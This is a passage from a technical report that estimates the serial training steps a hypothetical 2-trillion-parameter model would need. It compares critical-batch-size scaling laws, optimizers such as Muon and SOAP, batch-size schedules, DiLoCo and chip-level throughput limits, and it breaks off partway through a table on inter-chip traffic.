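To the step counts they fitted *S* = *a* + *b*/*B*, which is the 2018 curve with *a* as the minimum number of steps and *b* as the minimum data. Their definition of the critical batch size is stricter, however. It is the batch at which the run needs 20 percent more data than it would with 256 sequences, which works out as

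*B*\* = 0.2 × *b*/*a* + 1.2 × 256 sequences

The ratio *b*/*a* is the critical batch size in the 2018 sense, where the run uses twice the minimum data. For large runs the second term is negligible, so *B*\* is about a fifth of *B*crit. These are the values that follow from the team's fits:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Minimum steps | Batch with 20 percent extra data (tokens) | *B*crit, 2018 definition (tokens) |
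|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 1,294 | 0.38 million | 1.1 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 1,752 | 0.49 million | 1.7 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 2,095 | 0.71 million | 2.8 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 2,460 | 0.97 million | 4.0 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 3,897 | 1.30 million | 5.7 million |

A sweep of nine batch sizes takes about nine times as much computation as one run, before any tuning. To save computation, the team tuned most settings only on the 151-million-parameter model and reused them for the others, adjusting just two averaging rates for each model and batch size. With the 1.2-billion-parameter model and a batch of 1,024 sequences, the best choice of these rates reached the target over 5,000 steps sooner than the next best. The fitted curve predicts a run of about 46,000 steps, so using the next-best choice would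 have added more than 10 percent to the step count, over half of the 20 percent increase that defines the critical batch size.

### Why the limit follows the data

In compute-optimal training, larger models also get more data, so the table can't show which of the two raises the critical batch size. To separate them, Zhang's team first trained models of different sizes to the losses those models reach with 3.07 billion tokens. The critical batch size grew only as the 0.087th power of model size, so an eightfold larger model could use a batch just 20 percent larger. The team then kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from 0.28 to 4 times the compute-optimal amount. The critical batch size grew about as much as it had when model size and data increased together. It made no difference whether the team enlarged a model by widening or deepening it. Sequence length, from 512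 to 4,096 tokens, also made no difference as long as the team measured the batch in tokens.

They offer a theoretical reason for each half of the result. For model size, they argue that very wide networks with suitable starting weights all learn in nearly the same way. Past some width, widening the network further hardly changes the loss after a given number of steps, whatever the batch size, so it hardly changes the number of steps needed to reach a target loss either.

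An analysis of linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable, suggests why the critical batch size grows with the amount of data. With a fixed amount of data, the final error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio, η/*B*. A higher ratio moves the weights further towards the solution but leaves more noise in them. More data gives the weights longer to get there, so the best ratio is lower. Training diverges if the learning rate is too high, so to finish in the fewest steps, a developer sets it near that ceiling and raises the batch size until the ratio is right. A lower best ratio therefore requires a larger batch. The theory predicts that the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, but the power depends on statistical properties of the data and is zero under some conditions. The measured power of 0.47 is therefore an empirical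 result about language models.

Small models trained on a lot of text can therefore use very large batches. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on about 12 trillion tokens, some 1,400 per parameter. Zhang's law puts its batch size limit at about 25 million tokens, more than half the limit for the running example, which has over 200 times as many parameters.

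### Two coefficients for the same law

Later authors quote Zhang's law with two different coefficients, 22.91 and 17.75. The original paper gives *B*\* = 22.91 × *D*^0.47 and states that *D* is in billions of tokens, but its own forecasts fit the formula only if *D* is in millions. For 30 billion tokens, the paper forecasts a critical batch size of 2,833 sequences. The formula gives 113 with *D* = 30 and about 2,900 with *D* = 30,000, and rounding in the exponent explains the remaining difference. A power law fitted to the five measurements in the table above, with tokens in millions, confirms the unit by giving a coefficient of 22.9 and an exponent of 0.467.

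The result is a number of sequences, each 512 tokens long. Converting everything to plain tokens gives

**_B_\* = 512 × 22.91 × (*D*/10⁶)^0.47 ≈ 17.75 × *D*^0.47**

so 17.75 is the right coefficient for plain tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts 22.91 into a formula for the batch size in tokens, which makes the limit 29 percent too high. The paper then subtracts 20 percent as a safety margin, and this roughly cancels the error. The damage is small only by luck, because the two unit conversions nearly offset each other.

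Zhang's team also published versions of the law for 10 percent and 50 percent extra data, and these are harder to correct. At 24.6 billion tokens, the 10, 20 and 50 percent versions all give about 2,600 sequences, whereas the fitted curve for the 1.2-billion-parameter model gives about 1,400, 2,500 and 5,900 respectively. For a tolerance other than 20 percent, it is better to start from the 20 percent law and convert with the 2018 curve.

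### Fitting one formula to many runs

A fourth approach is to fit a formula for the loss to a large collection of runs, including runs with poorly chosen batch sizes. With model size *N*, batch size *B* and number of steps *S*, Schaipp's formula is

loss = *c*₀ + *c*₁/*N*^α + *c*₂/*B*^β + *c*₃/*S*^γ

The third term is the penalty for a small batch, and the fourth is the penalty for few steps. The formula also gives the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss at any batch size. The relation between batch size and steps barely changes with model size but changes considerably with the amount of data, both in the formula and in Zhang's experiments.

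Producing the runs takes a lot of compute. Schaipp used a public collection from Li and colleagues (2025) that contains about 3,000 runs and took nearly a million GPU-hours. He kept only the best learning rate for each combination, which left 246 results. He found that using only two batch sizes for each model size and amount of data would have given nearly the same answer with 28 percent of the runs.

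The formula predicts the best batch size well but is less reliable for the loss. The fitted value of *c*₀ is about zero, which would mean that a big enough model with enough data could predict text perfectly. The predicted losses also miss the measured ones for very small and very large amounts of data. Schaipp therefore fitted separate curves for each combination of model size and data to find out how much compute an oversized batch wastes. As a rule of thumb, the batch sizes that waste at most 5 percent of compute range from half the optimum to twice the optimum.

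*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* fits a different curve. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. During the constant phase, the researchers found that larger batches eventually need less data than smaller ones to reach the same loss, which is impossible under the 2018 curve. Their new curve has a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss, and a larger optimal batch size, which reaches it with the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls. But all their runs, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, used the same learning rate. A rate that suits large batches leaves small-batch runs fluctuating around a loss they can't get below, and a lower rate might have removed the effect.

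### Optimal and critical batch sizes

Most published scaling laws for batch size predict the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given number of tokens. The critical batch size is the largest that keeps waste within a stated limit, so it can't be smaller than the optimal batch size in the same setup. A developer who wants to finish training quickly needs the critical batch size.

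Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, modeled the critical batch size as a function of the loss alone. Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that it grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, which is close to Zhang's result. They also fitted a law for the optimal batch size, as did Li and colleagues, who call theirs the Step Law. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) instead relates the optimal batch size to training compute *C* in FLOP. Shuai and colleagues (2024) do the same, and Min (2026) quotes both laws in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*.

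| Law | What it gives | Formula, in tokens | Batch size, running example | Steps for 41 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | critical, twice the minimum data | 2 × 10⁸ ÷ loss^4.8 | 10 million | 4.0 million |
| Zhang | critical, 20 percent extra data | 17.75 × *D*^0.47 | 44 million | 0.92 million |
| Merrill | critical, loss within 0.01 | constant after the early rise | 17 million | 2.4 million |
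| Bergsma | optimal | 0.0306 × sequence length × *D*^0.383 | 10 million (sequences of 2,048) | 4.0 million |
| Li (Step Law) | optimal | 0.58 × *D*^0.571 | 34 million | 1.2 million |
| Schaipp | optimal | 0.667 × *D*^0.566 | 34 million | 1.2 million |
| DeepSeek LLM | optimal | 0.292 × *C*^0.327 | 158 million | 0.26 million |
| Shuai | optimal | 6,420 × *C*^0.102 | 3.4 million | 12 million |
| *How to Set the Batch Size* | minimum and optimal | separate curve for each target loss | none | none |

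The last column is 41 trillion tokens divided by the batch size. Kaplan's figure assumes a loss of 1.86, which the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues gives for the running example. Kaplan's figure is a rough guide, because losses measured on different texts and with different tokenizers aren't comparable.

Small differences in the exponents of the laws for the optimal batch size lead to large disagreements at larger scales. The DeepSeek and Shuai laws differ by a factor of 1.7 at 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of more than 45 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Li's and Schaipp's laws agree closely, but they come from the same runs, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

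DeepSeek's optimum for the running example also contradicts Zhang's critical batch size, since it is more than three times as large. The Step Law's optimum is below Zhang's limit at this scale, but it grows faster and would exceed it at about 500 trillion tokens. The training setups differ, so the laws need not agree exactly. But if the optimum grows as fast as Li, Schaipp and DeepSeek found, Zhang's exponent is probably too low for very large runs.

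### How many steps the running example needs

Zhang's law gives the running example a critical batch size of 44 million tokens, so training on its 41 trillion tokens takes 0.92 million steps. At that batch size, however, the model ends with a slightly higher loss than it would with small batches. Reaching the same loss takes 20 percent more data, which raises the totals to 49 trillion tokens and 1.1 million steps. The mistaken coefficient of 22.91 would give a critical batch size of 57 million tokens and 0.71 million steps.

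The 2018 curve extends this to other tolerances. If 44 million tokens is a fifth of *B*crit, then *B*crit is about 220 million tokens. Taking 41 trillion tokens as the minimum data gives these options:

| Extra data | Batch size | Total tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 11 million | 43 trillion | 3.9 million |
| 10 percent | 22 million | 45 trillion | 2.0 million |
| 20 percent | 44 million | 49 trillion | 1.1 million |
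| 50 percent | 111 million | 61 trillion | 0.55 million |
| 100 percent | 221 million | 82 trillion | 0.37 million |

The number of steps can't fall below about 0.18 million on this curve, however much data the developer is willing to use.

Merrill's plateau gives 2.4 million steps instead, and the different definitions explain only part of the gap. At 600 billion tokens, near the length of the OLMo 1B runs, Merrill's 17 million tokens is almost three times Zhang's limit of 6 million. Zhang's limit keeps growing with the data and passes the plateau at about 5 trillion tokens. The main disagreement is therefore whether the limit keeps rising in very long runs. Merrill and his co-authors leave open whether their curve can be reconciled with the growth Zhang and Bergsma found.

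Both estimates extrapolate far beyond what the teams measured. Zhang's team fitted the law to data sizes of up to 25 billion tokens, while the running example uses 1,700 times as much data and a model larger by about the same factor. Merrill's team came closer, with a last checkpoint at one-twentieth of the example's data and a model with 1/290 of its parameters. The smaller extrapolation would make Merrill's figure more trustworthy, but the team's test can't distinguish a batch that wastes data from one that needs more than 60 steps to settle.

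Zhang's own measurements suggest the exponent of 0.47 could be too low. The definition of *B*\* includes a fixed 307 sequences, which is 41 percent of the total for the smallest model and 12 percent for the largest. This fixed part makes growth look slower than it is. The ratio *b*/*a*, which excludes it, grew roughly as *D*^0.62 over the same five models. Extrapolating that instead gives a batch of about 120 million tokens with 20 percent extra data, and 0.35 million steps for 41 trillion tokens. Five points covering a 14-fold range of data can't settle which exponent holds at 1,700 times more data. Schaipp's rule of thumb also suggests the batch could be larger, since it allows 67 million tokens per batch, twice his optimum, for only 5 percent wasted compute.

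About one million steps is a reasonable central estimate for a developer using Adam, but the measurements are consistent with anything from 0.35 million to 2.4 million.

### Batch sizes that developers use

The batch sizes used to train large open models provide a rough check. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, increasing the batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens during the run. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and, after the first 469 billion, used batches of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 63 million tokens. Moonshot AI reports using 67 million tokens per batch and 15.5 trillion tokens in total for its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 (2025).

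For runs of this length, Zhang's law gives a limit of about 28 million tokens. Meta stayed below it, while DeepSeek and Moonshot used batches more than twice that size. Moonshot's optimizer, Muon, tolerates larger batches than Adam, but DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW. If Zhang's law were exact, DeepSeek's batch would have required about 46 percent more data than the minimum. A developer might accept that to keep a huge cluster busy, but DeepSeek had only 2,048 GPUs, so it probably expected to waste much less. This is another reason to think that 44 million tokens is somewhat low for the running example. With DeepSeek's batch size, the running example would take 650,000 steps.

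### When the data repeats

All of these estimates assume that every batch contains new text. The running example needs 41 trillion tokens of new text, and a developer with less would have to train on the same text several times. Min studied the extreme case, in which computing power is plentiful and a model trains repeatedly on a small data set until it stops improving. She trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion distinct tokens, tuning the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) and the number of passes separately for each batch size.

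All three models did best with about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 0.26 million tokens per batch. Public training recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did best after 20 passes through its data, the DeepSeek and Shuai laws recommend batches 4.7 and 2.9 times larger. Going from 64 to 512 sequences raised that model's loss on held-out text from 2.977 to 3.124, even though it eventually fitted its training text better. According to Min, noise from small batches keeps a model from memorising text it sees repeatedly. This is the old concern about large batches, and it mostly disappears when a model sees its data only once.

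Other ways of preventing memorisation recover part of the loss. Min repacked the documents into new sequences on every pass and changed how the model stores and regularises its token representations. The gap between batches of 64 and 512 sequences then shrank from 0.147 to 0.084, and the best batch size for the two smaller models doubled. She also tried other substitutes for small batches, including adding artificial noise to the gradients of large ones, but found no clear or consistent improvement.

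Training with small batches and many passes takes a very long time. By Min's extrapolation, a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years to get near its best loss. A deadline makes larger batches a better choice, but the best size is not always the largest that the available chips allow. In some of her comparisons, a small batch on fewer GPUs reached a lower loss than a large batch on more GPUs in the same time. A frontier run that repeats its data two or three times is far from these conditions, and nobody has measured how much its critical batch size would fall.

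## Methods that raise the batch-size limit

The estimate of about one million steps assumes that the developer trains with Adam and keeps the batch size constant. Some other optimizers work with larger batches, and increasing the batch size during the run can further reduce the number of steps. In a third approach, groups of chips train separately and merge their weights every few hundred steps, which mostly reduces communication between the groups.

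### Why curvature makes large batches pay

Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction. The steepest directions limit that rate, so movement along the nearly flat ones is slow. A larger batch can't speed up this movement, because it only reduces noise, and noise isn't the cause of the slowness. Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that steps are shorter in steep directions and longer in flat ones.

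Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, analysed this with a noisy quadratic model, a loss function simple enough to solve exactly. (Guodong Zhang, the first author, is a different person from Hanlin Zhang, whose team measured the scaling law in the previous section.) The loss is a sum of parabolas, one for each direction, with curvature *h* and gradient noise of variance *c*/*B*. After *t* steps at learning rate η, the expected loss in one direction is

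(1 − η*h*)^(2*t*) × starting loss + [1 − (1 − η*h*)^(2*t*)] × η*c* ÷ (2*B*(2 − η*h*))

The first term shrinks at a rate that depends on η*h*. The second grows towards a noise floor, where each step adds as much error as it removes. A larger batch lowers the floor but doesn't change the first term. Newton's method, the strongest form of preconditioning, divides the gradient in each direction by *h*. This makes all directions converge equally fast, but it also amplifies the noise in the flat directions.

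Suppose a loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, with the same gradient noise in both. At a learning rate of 1, gradient descent needs 229 steps to shrink the starting loss in the flat direction 100-fold. Newton's method removes that loss in one step, but its noise floor is 199 times higher. A batch 199 times larger brings the noise floor back down, and the single step then uses slightly less data than gradient descent's 229 steps at the original batch size. Gradient descent would still need 229 steps with the larger batch.

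In the team's experiments on neural networks, Adam and K-FAC, an optimizer that approximates each layer's curvature, had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that averaging the weights over recent steps lowers the noise floor without slowing convergence, so that a smaller batch gives the same speed-up.

### Muon and SOAP

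Adam rescales each weight separately and ignores the fact that most weights belong to matrices. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices. For each weight matrix, a step has three parts:

1. Add the new gradient to a running average of earlier gradients, *M*.
2. Orthogonalize *M*. Any matrix can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* hold directions and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of *M* along each of them, its singular values. Muon replaces *M* with approximately *UV*ᵀ, so the update is about as large along the weak directions as along the strong ones.
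3. Scale the result to the typical size of an Adam update, multiply it by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights, along with a small amount of weight decay.

Computing the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead divides *M* by its overall size to get a matrix *X*, and then repeats one formula five times, with coefficients that Sato, Naganuma and Iiduka (2025), in *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*, give as

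*X* ← 3.4445 *X* − 4.7750 (*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315 (*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

Each round turns a singular value *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. After five rounds, 0.5 becomes 0.77 and 0.01 becomes 0.70, although they began fifty-fold apart. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly.

Muon is closely related to Shampoo, an older optimizer that estimates curvature, though Muon itself never computes it. Shampoo keeps running averages of *GG*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*G*, where *G* is the gradient of one weight matrix. It uses these averages, which approximate the layer's curvature, to precondition the gradient. If Shampoo used only the current gradient, its update would be exactly *UV*ᵀ. SOAP uses Shampoo's averages to find rotated coordinates in which the rows and columns of the gradient are nearly uncorrelated, runs Adam in those coordinates, and rotates the update back.

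### Fewer steps everywhere, or a higher limit?

A better optimizer can save steps without raising the critical batch size. On the 2018 curve, *S* = *S*min + *E*min/*B*. An optimizer that cuts both *S*min and *E*min by a third saves a third of the steps at every batch size and leaves the critical batch size, *E*min/*S*min, unchanged. If *S*min falls by a larger fraction than *E*min, the critical batch size rises, and the fraction of steps saved grows with batch size. Researchers have to compare optimizers at many batch sizes to tell these two cases apart.

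*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW by training 500-million-parameter models at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, on 8 to 128 chips. With the same number of chips, Muon reached the target loss sooner. On a 1-billion-parameter model, AdamW needed more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss at every batch size. The ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's generally rose with batch size for easy targets, but stayed roughly constant for lower losses. Lower losses matter more for a frontier run, and there Muon's advantage looks more like a reduction in tokens at every batch size than a higher batch-size limit. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens.

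Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested larger models and batches in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens, with batches of 25, 50 and 75 million tokens. The runs with larger batches started behind but caught up as training went on. The model trained with a batch of 75 million scored within about a point of the 25-million run on average in coding, mathematics and common sense, but 2.6 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Muon and a batch of 50 million reached a lower loss than one trained with AdamW and a batch of 25 million.

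Zhang's law puts Adam's batch-size limit at about 13 million tokens for a run of 3 trillion, so Muon did well at almost six times that limit. On a run of 1 trillion tokens, where the law gives a limit of 8 million, AdamW did worse with a batch size of 50 million tokens than with 25 million. But Khona and colleagues did not retune AdamW's averaging rates for the larger batch, which probably made AdamW look worse than it is.

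A second reason for caution is that the large models were mixtures of experts. With 6 of 128 experts active per token, a batch of 75 million tokens gives each expert about 3.5 million. Most of the parameters therefore trained at an ordinary batch size, and only the shared parts, such as attention, processed the full batch. Every weight in the running example's dense model would process the full batch.

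SOAP had to be modified to work at this scale. The standard version recomputes its rotated coordinates about every ten steps, without using the latest gradient. With large batches, the coordinates fell behind the gradient and training began to oscillate. A 621-million-parameter model recovered, but an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Updating the coordinates at every step, using the current gradient, fixed the problem. With this change and a better estimate of the gradient statistics, SOAP slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers tested both optimizers with batches of up to about 100 million tokens.

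Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) did the most careful tuning, though in a much smaller experiment. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, they retuned each of five optimizers at every batch size, training on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best at batch sizes from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million it fell to third, 0.021 behind Shampoo, and Muon also lost its small lead over Shampoo. They proved that such reversals can occur in the noisy quadratic model, where gradient descent can win at small batches and Newton's method at large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum. They also tried more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings when the batch grows, and no single rule worked best for both language models and image classifiers. A developer who moves to a very large batch therefore has to retune, which is hard to afford at frontier scale.

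Researchers can't yet calculate Muon's critical batch size from theory. Sato and colleagues derived a lower bound, but it contains quantities that nobody can observe directly. Raising momentum, the weight on earlier gradients, from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly halves this bound, because averaging gradients over steps partly substitutes for a larger batch.

### How much room is left

Muon and SOAP use only rough information about curvature. To measure the benefit of better information, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models of 45 and 150 million parameters with the full Gauss-Newton method in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. This is Newton's method with a simplified Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the model itself. For 150 million parameters, this matrix would have more than 10^16 entries,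 so they never computed it. At each step, they replaced the model with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, used Muon to minimise the result, and then searched the line from the old weights to the new ones for the best point.

The team gave each optimizer a batch so large that increasing it further would save no steps, and counted the steps to a loss of 3.25. Gauss-Newton took 54 steps, SOAP took 292, and Muon took 16 times as many as Gauss-Newton, or about 860. A version of Gauss-Newton that treated each layer separately took 78, so a practical optimizer could ignore the interactions between layers and still get most of the gain. The clearest evidence that these optimizers raise the batch-size limit itself comes from a separate test with a loss target of 3.4. AdamW stopped benefiting from larger batches at about 4 million tokens, while Muon and SOAP kept benefiting up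 to 12 million and Gauss-Newton was still improving at 40 million.

A run of 54 Gauss-Newton steps would still be long. Each step used 240 million tokens, which the team fed to Muon in batches of about 131,000. That makes about 1,800 inner steps for each outer step and 99,000 in all, and the inner steps must run one after another, as ordinary steps do. The researchers report that their method is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. They present the result as a target for methods that need less computation, and nobody has yet found one that comes close to it.

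Dang and colleagues increased the batch 16-fold partway through a run with Muon, which raised the loss relative to a run that kept the small batch. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions closed 35 to 59.5 percent of this gap over the next 8 percent of training. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3 percent. Much of the harm from a large batch may therefore come from using the wrong learning rate in very few directions.

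### Raising the batch during the run

Because the critical batch size is small early in training, Merrill and colleagues also tried starting with a small batch and enlarging it later. They trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens this way, beginning with batches of 4 million tokens. They doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, and each time multiplied the learning rate by √2. They kept the largest batch for a final phase of 50 billion tokens, during which the learning rate fell to zero.

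| Batch size | Final loss | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens throughout | 2.5486 | none |
| 4 million, rising to 17 million | 2.5433 | 43 percent |
| 17 million tokens throughout | 2.5506 | 75 percent |

Compared with using the small batch throughout, the batch warm-up saved 43 percent of the steps and slightly improved the loss. Using the large batch throughout saved more steps for almost the same loss. For the running example, which already assumes a large batch, warm-up mainly protects the early part of training. If the noise scale grows as the 0.47th power of the tokens seen, the 2018 theory implies that the best growing batch takes about 8 percent fewer steps than a constant one when both use 20 percent extra data.

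A different schedule enlarges the batch late in the run, when developers normally lower the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, if steps are small, two steps with learning rate η/2 and batch size *B* produce almost the same movement and noise as one step with learning rate η and batch size 2*B*. Adam complicates this because it divides the gradient by its recent size. When noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch shrinks that size by a factor of √2, so Adam's steps grow. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the learning rate by √2 and doubles the batch wherever a standard schedule would halve the learning rate.

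In theory, the fraction of steps that Seesaw still needs equals the standard schedule's average learning rate divided by its peak. Meterez and colleagues assume a schedule that lowers the learning rate along a quarter of a cosine wave. Its average is 2/π of the peak, so Seesaw should save 36 percent of the steps. They measured roughly this saving on models with 150, 300 and 600 million parameters, with each run starting near the model's critical batch size. Final losses were within 0.001 of the standard schedule's. As their theory predicted, enlarging the batch faster made the results worse.

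The saving depends on the schedule Seesaw replaces. Under the more common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls to zero along half a wave and averages half its peak, so the same calculation gives a saving of 50 percent. If the learning rate instead stays constant for 80 percent of the tokens and then falls linearly to zero, the saving is only 10 percent. Seesaw also needs a very large batch. By the time a cosine schedule would have cut the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, Seesaw has multiplied the batch by ten, so the developer needs ten times the chips to keep the time per step the same.

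The theory behind Seesaw also implies that Merrill's method, which raises the learning rate each time the batch size doubles, will eventually make training diverge. Merrill's run stayed stable but doubled the batch size only twice, so the two results are compatible.

### Less frequent synchronization

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a form of data parallelism in which each group of chips trains by itself for many steps instead of pooling gradients after each one. All groups start from the same weights, and each takes about 500 steps with AdamW on its own share of the data. The groups then average their weight changes, and a second optimizer with momentum uses this average as a gradient to update the shared weights. Every group starts the next round from the updated weights.

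DiLoCo clearly reduces communication, in this case by a factor of 500. Its effect on the number of serial steps is smaller, because the 500 local steps still have to happen one after another. It saves steps only to the extent that eight groups working apart make more progress than one group in the same number of steps. Douillard's team tested this on a model with 150 million parameters, using perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as the measure:

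| Method | Serial steps | Data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training with a batch eight times larger | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight groups | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One group, training eight times longer | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

On a small model, DiLoCo did better than an ordinary large batch with the same data and the same number of serial steps. It closed about half the gap to the run with eight times as many steps.

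*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) fitted scaling laws to models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. DiLoCo's results improved relative to ordinary data parallelism as models grew, and its best batch size was larger. It beat ordinary training even with a single group, where there is nothing to synchronize, so part of its advantage comes from the second optimizer. Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on three continents. That run showed that training can tolerate slow links, but it didn't measure whether DiLoCo saves serial steps. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, further reduces the demand on the network by exchanging part of the weights at a time while training continues.

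### What the running example gains

The best-supported gain comes from replacing Adam with Muon or SOAP. In the experiments by Abreu and colleagues, the batch size at which the benefits ran out rose about threefold, from 4 million to 12 million tokens, and NVIDIA's runs also succeeded with three times the usual batch. These are the step counts for the running example if it uses 20 percent extra data, or 49 trillion tokens:

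| Assumption | Batch size (tokens) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, Zhang's law | 44 million | 1.1 million |
| Muon or SOAP, limit three times higher | 133 million | 0.37 million |
| The same, with a 36 percent saving from Seesaw | 133 million at first, then rising | 0.24 million |
| Muon at the same multiple of Zhang's law as NVIDIA's largest Muon batch | 255 million | 0.19 million |

The third row is optimistic because both methods depend on gradient noise. Seesaw works only while noise dominates the gradient, and a larger batch reduces that noise. When Meterez and colleagues started with batches at least four times the critical size, Seesaw did worse than the standard schedule, and the gap widened as the batch grew. Near a minimum, an optimizer that takes steps of fixed length bounces back and forth across it, and only a lower learning rate can bring it closer. Muon may push back the point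 where this happens, but the Seesaw experiments used AdamW.

Some of the gains also overlap, because NVIDIA's large-batch runs with Muon already included a batch warm-up, while the AdamW runs they beat did not. If Adam's limit is higher than assumed in the first row, as DeepSeek-V3's batch size suggests, the improvement from Muon is smaller. The last row relies on mixture-of-experts models, in which most weights processed only part of each batch. Muon and SOAP also do extra work on whole matrices in every step, so training time falls by a somewhat smaller factor than the number of steps.

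The evidence supports at most a threefold reduction for a dense model, to about 400,000 steps. No one has tested any of these optimizers on a dense model of 2 trillion parameters. If the gain is smaller at that scale, the count could be close to Adam's 1.1 million steps. Reaching 200,000 steps would require the NVIDIA results to carry over in full.

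## How short a single step can be

The running example takes about 1.1 million steps, so each second per step adds nearly 13 days to the training run. Once the batch size is fixed at 44 million tokens, extra chips can only split the work of each step into smaller shares. Each step takes 6 × 2.04e12 × 44e6 ≈ 5.4e20 FLOP. At the assumed speed of 4e14 FLOP per second per chip, 100,000 chips finish a step in 13.5 seconds and a million chips in 1.35 seconds.

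The second figure is right only if the chips stay as fast when each has a tenth of the work. A chip's utilization is the share of its peak speed that goes into useful training work. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the example already assumes a utilization of only 40 percent. Utilization falls further when chips work on matrices that are too small, wait for data from other chips or sit idle in a pipeline. The delay of each message between chips also sets a minimum step time that adding chips cannot reduce. The most detailed public model of these limits is in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

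A quick warning sign is the number of tokens per chip per step:

| Run | Batch size (tokens) | Chips | Tokens per chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 million | 2,048 | 31,000 |
| Falcon-180B | 4 million | 4,096 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 million | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Running example | 44 million | 100,000 | 440 |
| Running example | 44 million | 1 million | 44 |

The sign is rough because a token takes more arithmetic in a larger model. In the running example, 44 tokens give a chip as much work as about 220 tokens would in Llama 3.1 405B, which is still less than a quarter of the work each of Meta's chips had.

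### Matrices too small to keep a chip busy

Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying a matrix of weights by a matrix of token data. An H100 can do about 1e15 multiply-and-add operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but it can move only 3.35e12 bytes per second to and from its main memory. To stay busy, it needs about 299 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying an *M* × *K* matrix by a *K* × *N* matrix takes *MKN* operations and moves *MK* + *KN* + *MN* bytes, so

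operations per byte = 1 ÷ (1/*M* + 1/*K* + 1/*N*)

If all three dimensions are equal, they must be about 900 for the chip to reach full speed. The ratio can never exceed the smallest dimension, so a chip that worked only on its own 44 tokens could reach at most 44/299, or 15 percent, of its peak speed.

No single chip could hold all 2 trillion parameters, so developers spread each copy of the model over many chips. If 4,096 chips share a copy, they process 180,000 tokens in each step, and each chip multiplies a small part of the weights by many tokens. This gives the matrices better proportions, but every additional chip still shrinks the piece that each chip handles.

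Larger models don't solve the problem. Training a compute-optimal model with twice the parameters takes four times the computation, so finishing in the same time takes four times as many chips. But each step contains only twice the arithmetic, unless the batch also grows.

One way around the memory limit is to spread each copy of the model over enough chips that its weights fit into the small, fast memory on the processors themselves. The chips then don't have to fetch the weights from main memory for each group of tokens, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that groups of 16 tokens would be enough.

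### Traffic between chips

Splitting a matrix multiplication leaves each chip with a partial result, and the chips have to add these up. In an efficient exchange, each chip receives about two numbers for every number in the result, however many chips take part. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out the total traffic per step for each way of dividing the work. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *B* the batch size in tokens, *d* the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token between layers) and *f* the larger width inside a layer, usually 4*d*:

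| Method | Numbers received per step, all chips together |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2*N* × (copies − 1) |
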